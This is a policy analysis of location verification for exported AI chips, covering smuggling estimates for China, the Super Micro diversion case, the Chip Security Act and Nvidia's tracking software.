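|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Mostly staff time, much of which software could save | Low | Low |
| Site visits | High, because inspectors must travel | High | High |
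| Fixed cameras | Lower than visits | Moderate, mainly during installation | Medium |
| Video walkthroughs | Lower than visits | Moderate | Medium |
| Random return requests | Lower than visits, but embassies need storage and trained staff | Moderate | High |
| Ping checks | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Low | High |

Documents can show that an American company didn't knowingly sell to a forbidden buyer, but they are much weaker evidence of where a chip is two resales later. Site visits are stronger evidence but not foolproof, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs and confirm doubtful serial numbers by having the chip prove its identity while it is switched on.

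Video has become less trustworthy as AI has become better at generating it. An auditor who directs a walkthrough live can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes it harder to substitute a recording. Fixed cameras can film one another, and a laser system developed for nuclear sites can detect movement around the equipment. Someone trying to evade both would have to fake the video and the laser readings at the same time.

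Avellar and Grunewald also draw a lesson from Iraq. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use all the information it had about a country. Chip inspectors would face the same difficulty, since checking 10,000 declared chips does not help them find an undeclared data centre.

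Random return requests require owners to send selected chips to an American embassy at short notice, without the need for an inspector or a camera. The sample can be small. If smugglers have taken 10 percent of a site's chips, 22 random requests have a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If they have taken 1 percent, the same chance requires about 230 requests. BIS could lend owners replacements while it examines their chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

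CSET disagrees with the high rating for this method. It judged each option by whether the result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only site visits and ping checks currently meet all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, its name for return requests, did not meet the security criterion. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip, and want embassy staff trained to notice. They also use a lower standard, counting a method as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. Embassies could partly fix the security problem by switching each chip on and having it prove its identity, though every embassy in the scheme would need suitable servers.

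### What can go wrong, and who should run the system

CSET expects location verification to help BIS by producing leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on avoiding it. Feldgoise told Tavenner it is "unknowable" how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

Location checks can fail because a chip in transit or in storage has no power or network connection and so can't reply. An adversary could also interfere deliberately. One who gained control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements, and a capable one might manipulate the delays between server and chip. IAPS thinks that most adversaries would not try but that moderately or highly advanced ones might succeed. The checks are therefore more likely to work against a small reseller in Malaysia than against a Chinese intelligence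 agency.

A fast reply is good evidence only if the key and the landmark server are both secure, so it matters who runs the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD run them, since they know their own products and can issue the firmware. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's argument is stronger, because a manufacturer earns money from every chip it sells, including those that end up in the wrong country, and might lose a large customer by reporting one. For now, the manufacturer is in charge, since Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use its own Fleet Intelligence software, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

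CSET proposes that BIS first let companies choose their own verification method, as long as it meets the four criteria, instead of requiring ping checks immediately. This would give industry time to develop and test the methods. BIS could then require whichever method worked best or continue to let companies choose.

### The claim that tracking won't work at scale

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, calls real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale" in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). Hoefer also doubts that officials would learn much from knowing a chip's location. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or helping to train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Hoefer fears that a tracking system would give hackers a new target, and that honest companies would pay for it while smugglers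 found ways around it. Instead of tracking, Hoefer favors better vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies.

The point about Singapore is correct, and CSET accepts that location checks can't show who is using a chip. But an unlicensed H200 in Shenzhen is a violation no matter who uses it, so location is enough there. Vetting does not help when a buyer passes every check and then resells the chips.

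Some of the security objections apply to designs that few experts now propose, such as chips with GPS components. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a ping check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". The registry is a bigger concern because it would list the locations of some of the world's most valuable computers, and whoever ran it would have to protect it.

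In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the pending Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips.

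Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across all its data centres to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, tracking a very large number of chips is possible. But Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so its system doesn't have to deal with customers who try to evade it.

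The industry's complaint that location verification is untested is therefore more persuasive than its complaint that it is infeasible. Even supporters disagree about how long the work would take. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible in 2025 but estimated that it would take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year would be enough. The testing period that CSET proposes could settle much of this if BIS learned how many chips failed their checks and how many of those were actually missing.

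## Smuggling to China and what stopping it would do to the lead

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence that the number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and roughly as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. Tracking exported chips helps the American lead mainly by reducing smuggling, so the amount smuggled limits how much tracking can achieve.

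### Known cases and the modelled remainder

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip smuggling to China from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations and leaving out failed attempts. The allegations total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that, one involving Super Micro (about 141,000) and the other Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000).

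Courts have yet to rule on most of these allegations. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from missing chips rather than from sightings in China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 as possible diversion, and its model allows that none of them reached China.

To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share journalists and investigators detect. It assumed about a quarter, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If the known cases brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China, for example, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, about 160,000 at 80 percent, and 1.3 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI ran many such calculations with randomly drawn inputs and got a median of 530,000. The evidence for the detection rate is thin,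 since Epoch AI based the rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024, reporters for two American newspapers each found between 70 and 100 sellers. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips in a year, they would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that these sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, so the year's total would be about 146,000. Its full calculation for both years has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

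The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher estimate, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the method behind the lower one. Epoch AI explains that averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up. Readers who trust the indictments more than the counts of sellers might prefer the estimate of 530,000.

Two other estimates are similar. Researchers at CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the estimates are not independent, which weakens the support they give each other. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of the Chinese market.

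Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smugglers had begun carrying the more powerful Blackwell chips, and the three-month halt to H20 sales gave Chinese buyers another reason to buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI does not predict whether the growth will continue, since prosecutors have broken up several large operations.

### How the chips get there

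C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped three smuggling routes to China using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Some chips go to Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The sellers were companies without credentials that bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

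Other chips pass through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS found 50 such shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about as much as nine of the universities' chips.

C4ADS traced the remaining route through the ownership of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ownership is complex, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A company like this can order chips openly, and an exporter who checks only the name on the order won't learn who owns it.

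The university purchases and the 50 shipments together come to about $15 million, while the Super Micro case alone involves $2.5 billion. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Still, the gap suggests that a few large schemes may account for most of the smuggling. That would help tracking, since officials could start with a few large buyers. But the gap may also reflect which cases prosecutors choose to pursue.

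Smugglers often invent a buyer. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company to send 400 older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two more of their shipments. Another group allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million using false papers that named buyers in Thailand. When one partner drafted a sales pitch that mentioned Chinese customers, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A company's compliance checks blocked the server order.

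### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". One has since pleaded guilty, but the account that follows consists of allegations.

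According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers that were really for customers in China. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives forged records to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

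Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there.

To hide the missing servers, the defendants placed thousands of non-working replicas at the sites where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro carried out an audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun also made false statements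 to the Commerce officer.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was postponed from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Fortune (2026). Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

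On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case and alleged that the conspirators had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao, who is also a fugitive, allegedly used his own companies to hide who was buying. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

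Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw allegedly responded by asking Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. Megaspeed has said it runs a lawful business.

The new charges raise the possibility that Epoch AI counted some servers twice in its total. It counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips separately because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies. If the two cases overlap completely, the documented total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. The real overlap is probably much smaller, because Epoch AI's Megaspeed figure comes from chips that Megaspeed imported itself, whereas Shao allegedly kept Megaspeed's name off his orders.

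### Which checks might have exposed it

If the defendants forged the export documents, as prosecutors allege, those documents would not have exposed the scheme. A chip registry alone would have been little better, because an inspector checking stickers against its serial numbers could have found a match on every replica.

Attestation, which verifies a chip's identity, would have been much harder to fool because replica servers contain no Nvidia chips. If an inspector had chosen ten servers, plugged them in and run the check, all ten would have failed. Requiring Company-1 to return randomly chosen chips might also have worked, since it would have had only a day or two to get them back from China.

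Ping checks would have been less certain to expose the scheme. The servers were supposedly in storage, so a lack of responses would have seemed normal at first. BIS would have needed a rule requiring chips to come online within, say, 60 days of delivery. Under that rule, the servers that left for China in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, about a month before Super Micro's audit and five months before the replicas were ready for the Commerce Department. BIS could then have stopped further sales to Company-1, though it would not have recovered the servers.

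Super Micro's compliance staff could have asked to see the data centre that would power the servers, which might have been cheaper than any check on the chips themselves. Prosecutors say that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells. On Aschenbrenner's figures, even 80,000 H100s would need about 80 megawatts of power.

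### What halving the smuggling would do to China's compute

Epoch AI calculates that documented smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute China imported legally or made itself. This implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings China's total to about 1.86 million. Enforcement that halved the smuggling would have cut that total by 330,000, or about 18 percent.

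| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share | Cut if smuggling had halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% | 10% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% | 18% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% | 29% |

The figure of 1.2 million is rough, but it fits the CSIS projection that China would have about 4.6 million chips from legal and domestic sources at the end of 2025. Together, the two figures imply that the average chip would be about a quarter as powerful as an H100, which is plausible because most of those chips were weakened Nvidia models or Huawei chips.

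The halving is an assumption, since nobody knows how much smuggling location checks would deter. Another assumption in the table is that Chinese buyers would not replace the lost chips. Some would buy from Huawei or rent chips abroad, so the actual cut would be smaller. A smuggled chip may also be worth less to its owner than a legal one, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems.

Tracking introduced now can't recover chips already smuggled into China. The table shows what would have happened if checks had been in place from the start. If checks had begun in January 2025 and halved smuggling in that year alone, China would have had about 240,000 fewer H100-equivalents, or 13 percent less compute.

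The change looks smaller when compared with the rest of the world's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is roughly 3 percent of the global stock, which implies a global stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the world had about 11 times as much compute as China. If half of the smuggled chips had stayed outside China, it would have had about 13 times as much.

Under a capability cap, the chips already in China would be a more urgent problem than future shipments. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled stock is more than six times the size of the largest training cluster that Aschenbrenner expected in 2024. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would have to find those chips with Beijing's help. A government that only wants to stay ahead can accept their loss and concentrate on stopping future shipments.

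### Compute that export tracking does not reach

Tracking does not stop licensed sales. Nvidia's sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were $2.4 billion, almost as much as the value of all the servers in the Super Micro case.

Tracking exports also does nothing about the chips China makes. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese suppliers to take 90% of the home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes the two companies as set to dominate the supply of chips for Chinese AI servers while Nvidia retreats.

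Huawei can hold a large share of the Chinese market and still make little compute compared with Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. At that ratio, if 4 percent of Nvidia's output leaked to China, it would add as much compute as everything Huawei makes. Small leaks therefore matter more to China than they would if Huawei were a close competitor.

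Huawei plans to put more computing power into each chip and connect far more chips into a single system. Somala and Bye expect large improvements by 2030 but think export controls will keep Huawei from catching up. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip's processor busy. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese manufacturer was making it in volume. Huawei ships its own version without naming the supplier. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore do more to limit Chinese production than any check on Nvidia's chips.

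Chips rented abroad also pass a location check, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate. The November rule requires a licence only above about 760 H100s' worth of compute in a data centre, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, 7,000 in total, without reaching the threshold. BIS might treat this as evasion, but it would first have to discover that ten customers with different names were the same company. Chips spread over ten sites would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for experiments and for answering users.

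Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective and fairly invasive, and no one yet uses them to enforce export controls. They also recommend that exporters search company records for hidden owners before a sale. This might help with a buyer like Megaspeed, but it would not reveal a customer who signs up later.

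If tracking makes smuggling more expensive, some Chinese buyers will probably rent chips in data centres abroad instead. That would still help Washington a little, because BIS can press a Malaysian data centre to cut off a customer but has no such influence over a data centre in Shenzhen.

Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. This still takes chips, but far fewer than developing the same abilities from scratch, so a country short of compute has good reason to do it. A location check on the American company's chips would not detect distillation, since the chips would be in their usual place, running the model for a customer.

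### From compute to a lead in models

The lead in models is much narrower than the lead in compute. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. The leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American model of the same kind, was about six months behind, although Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. (Amazon was aiming for a fast, cheap model, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

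The gap depends on what the benchmarks measure. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Distillation may raise a model's scores on common tests more than its ability to do unfamiliar work. None of these comparisons include the stronger models that American laboratories haven't released.

Egan estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. By this rough measure, a developer with 18 percent less compute would have to wait a little over two months for better methods to make up the difference. The delay would be about one month under Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and about four months under its high estimate.

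But China has about one-eleventh as much compute as the rest of the world, and the same calculation would put it more than two years behind, far more than Raschka's three months. The method overstates the gap partly because American compute is divided among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, and partly because Chinese developers learn from published research and from American models. Halving the smuggling would therefore probably have added less than two months to the lead.

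People who doubt that chip denial works can point to the size of the US lead. DeepSeek's R1 appeared a little over four months after the OpenAI model it roughly matched, and nearly two years later the best Chinese open model was about three months behind. The two comparisons use different methods, but neither is evidence that the controls have widened the gap. Huawei and Cambricon have also gained customers that Nvidia lost, which may make the controls less useful later.

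Supporters reply that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. Nobody can observe that, though the DeepSeek chief executive's complaint about chip bans is some evidence that the controls slowed the company down. The smuggling estimates also help their case, because if about a third of China's compute was smuggled, the United States never fully cut China off from chips, and the narrow gap doesn't show what strict enforcement would do.

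Even if enforcement had stopped all the smuggling, China would still have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice what xAI had. That would be enough for one or two leading developers if Beijing concentrated the chips, but many companies and universities share them. Smuggled chips also seem to be scattered, since sellers describe orders of a few hundred at a time, so halving the supply might hurt small buyers more than the laboratories closest to the American frontier.

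Compute could matter more if AI systems take over more of the research. Aschenbrenner expects that a country with three times the compute could run about three times as many automated researchers, and copying a rival's released models would not make up for that. On this view, chips smuggled in 2027 could matter more than those smuggled in 2025, even if the gap between released models stays at a few months until then.

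## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking software

Smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, but a year later no American rule generally required location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would require them, and by early December 2026 it was close to passing. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican published on 8 December, would newly require businesses to track their chips.

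Nvidia declined to endorse the Chip Security Act in 2025, but it now requires location checks from some of its foreign customers. Its scheme covers fewer buyers than the bill would, and Nvidia can end it at any time.

### What exporters would have to do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, set out the duty in full in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he proposed in June as an addition to the defence bill. Negotiators may have changed some details since. The amendment covers AI chips on the American export control list, and computers containing them, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres. That includes Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips and AMD's competing products. Gaming cards, ordinary processors and chips that route network traffic are exempt.

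The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that a Malaysian company installed in 2025 would apparently not be covered until the company sold it. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so the bill would not help enforce a capability cap on American laboratories. If smugglers bought chips in California, nobody would have to check those chips while they were still in the country.

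Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. As with the Action Plan's check, neither an unauthorised move from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta nor remote use from Beijing would count as such a diversion.

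The mechanism doesn't have to be on the chip. Inspectors could audit the data centre periodically, or a landmark server could ping the chips. An American company that controls the operation, repair and disposal of its chips could certify that it still has them all. Commerce could also accept other methods if they showed with "significant confidence" that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country.

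Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it might accept Microsoft's certificate for a data centre in Malaysia while requiring weekly pings from a new cloud company in Thailand. This makes sense because the risk of diversion varies, but it would also make the law's effectiveness depend on the rule Commerce wrote.

Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, worries that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. If owners know when auditors are coming, they can move whatever they want to hide. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare replica servers for an inspection. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits, which the bill allows.

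### What would happen when a check failed

A chip would keep working after a failed check. Commerce's rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when they can't confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. They might also have to report signs of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a location. But Commerce could require checks without requiring anyone to report failures, and BIS would then learn about a missing chip only by asking.

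The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department verify the owner and location of any covered chip abroad, and demand information from the companies that design, sell, distribute or guard it. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which is the chip registry that Avellar and Grunewald recommend. Breaking the rules would count as an export control violation, with the usual penalties.

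The bill also includes a clause that prevents it from being read as directing Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing, or any other feature that might hinder how a chip functions. Geofencing would make a chip stop working, or work less well, outside a permitted area. Another clause does the same for location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, so Nvidia could comply with a software or firmware update.

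Commerce could not cite the Chip Security Act as authority for installing kill switches, but the bill does not ban them. A future administration that wanted them would have to find authority in the department's other export control powers, which the bill leaves unchanged.

### A looser bill than the original

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It was shorter and much stricter than Huizenga's amendment. Commerce would have had 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with a licence or other authorisation would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong user had it, or that someone had tampered with it.

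Cotton's bill would also have required the Commerce Department to study features that go well beyond locating a chip. One was "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. Another was a way to change how smuggled chips work, which could mean disabling them. Within two years, Commerce would have had to mandate any features it had studied and judged appropriate.

Workload verification would be more useful for enforcing a capability cap than for keeping chips out of China, because inspectors enforcing a limit on training need to know what chips are doing. Cotton probably had smugglers and their customers in mind, but exported chips might have ended up with most of the equipment needed to enforce a cap, under a law its sponsors supported as a way to stay ahead of China. Huizenga's amendment mentions neither feature. It still provides for studies of better security, but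 Commerce could ignore the results.

Legislators loosened the bill in stages. In July 2025, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) introduced the choice between audits, company certificates and pings. In August, another amendment (U.S. Congress, 2025) extended the deadline to a year but still required a mechanism that permitted location verification. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the bill would have made Commerce require checks only to the extent that they were consistent with its own recommendations to Congress.

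Those recommendations would be due 210 days after the bill became law, followed by a draft rule at 270 days and the final rule within a year. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce would report in late July 2027, publish the draft in late September and issue the final rule by the end of the year.

Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry produced the longer deadline, but there was also a practical case for it. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that building the checks could take as little as six months, so the original deadline was possible only if everything went well. Other estimates range from one to four years.

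The delay could, however, allow more smuggling. If smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 240,000 more H100-equivalents would reach China between the old deadline and the new one. Location checks would have stopped only some of them, and Commerce could finish before the new deadline.

### From the committee vote to the defence bill

Huizenga and seven other sponsors, four Republicans and four Democrats in all, had introduced the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week after Cotton's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the effort new urgency. It also reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, but Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*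 gives the result as 42 to 0.

Bills often stall after a committee vote because neither chamber finds time for them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act therefore tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. An attempt the year before had failed to make the chip bill law. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

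By November senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill. The scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had drawn attention to all three. On 30 November Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for the defence bill to keep advanced American technology from China. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval they needed.

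The resulting text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), runs to more than 4,000 pages. It was released on 8 December, and the House expected to vote on it as early as that week. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature, so the tracking requirement was not yet law.

The other chip measures would make tracking more useful. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Any Blackwell chip that a location check found in China would then be illegal, with no need to look up a licence. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, a problem that location checks on American chips can't address. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act,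 though it would still stop sales of several critical tools.

However, if Commerce takes the full year to write its tracking rule, the rule will overlap with the Blackwell ban for only six months. After that, BIS could keep refusing licences for Blackwell chips, or it could change its mind, as it did with the H200.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's Republican supporters describe it as a way to stay ahead in AI. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, says the bill is "about winning the AI Arms Race" and that exporters need confidence that their chips won't reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, adds that the bill will protect American jobs.

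Moolenaar and Huizenga also present the bill as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, and Huizenga says the administration gave technical advice on it. That presumably made the bill more acceptable to Republicans who might otherwise have seen it as a new regulation on a successful American industry. Congress could also use the bill to turn the plan's advice to "explore" location checks into an obligation.

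FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) urged committee members to vote for the bill, calling it critical and bipartisan. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked for mandatory location verification in its advice on the Action Plan, though it named rogue actors as the main target. The bill would only partly serve that aim, because it covers arms-embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea but would not trigger an alert if a terrorist group got chips in Malaysia and used them there.

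Some evidence suggests that the public supports the wider policy. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) describes a survey in which 64 percent of Americans wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred letting American firms sell their technology abroad. In the same survey, 57 percent favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. Neither question was about tracking.

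The main opponents are chip companies. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility first, and warned that the bill might cost too much without achieving its goals. The Semiconductor Industry Association was still questioning feasibility in March 2026.

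Huizenga's amendment meets several of these objections. Commerce would have to study costs and feasibility, consult the industry and report to Congress before it wrote the final rule. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would have no duties. The amendment doesn't meet the industry's objection to having a mandate at all, but that objection is weaker, because a review with no obligation at the end could last for years, and smuggling would continue while companies discussed standards.

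Beijing also opposes the bill. When Congress moved to put the chip measures in the defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Nvidia's change of position

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases shows that Huang was wrong when he told reporters in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia would have had little reason to track its chips if none were being diverted.

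In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Washington had just agreed to let the company sell to China again. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies to check its location requires neither. But Nvidia seems to have regarded kill switches and location checks as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

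In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The data could also indicate which country a chip was in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software was optional, so it posed little threat to smugglers, who would leave it off.

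Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the bill's measures were feasible, which suggests that the company could have done more. Foster has an interest in the bill looking practical, but his account is consistent with Nvidia's own product, which already gathered some of the necessary data. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that he had not asked why the company didn't adopt such tools voluntarily.

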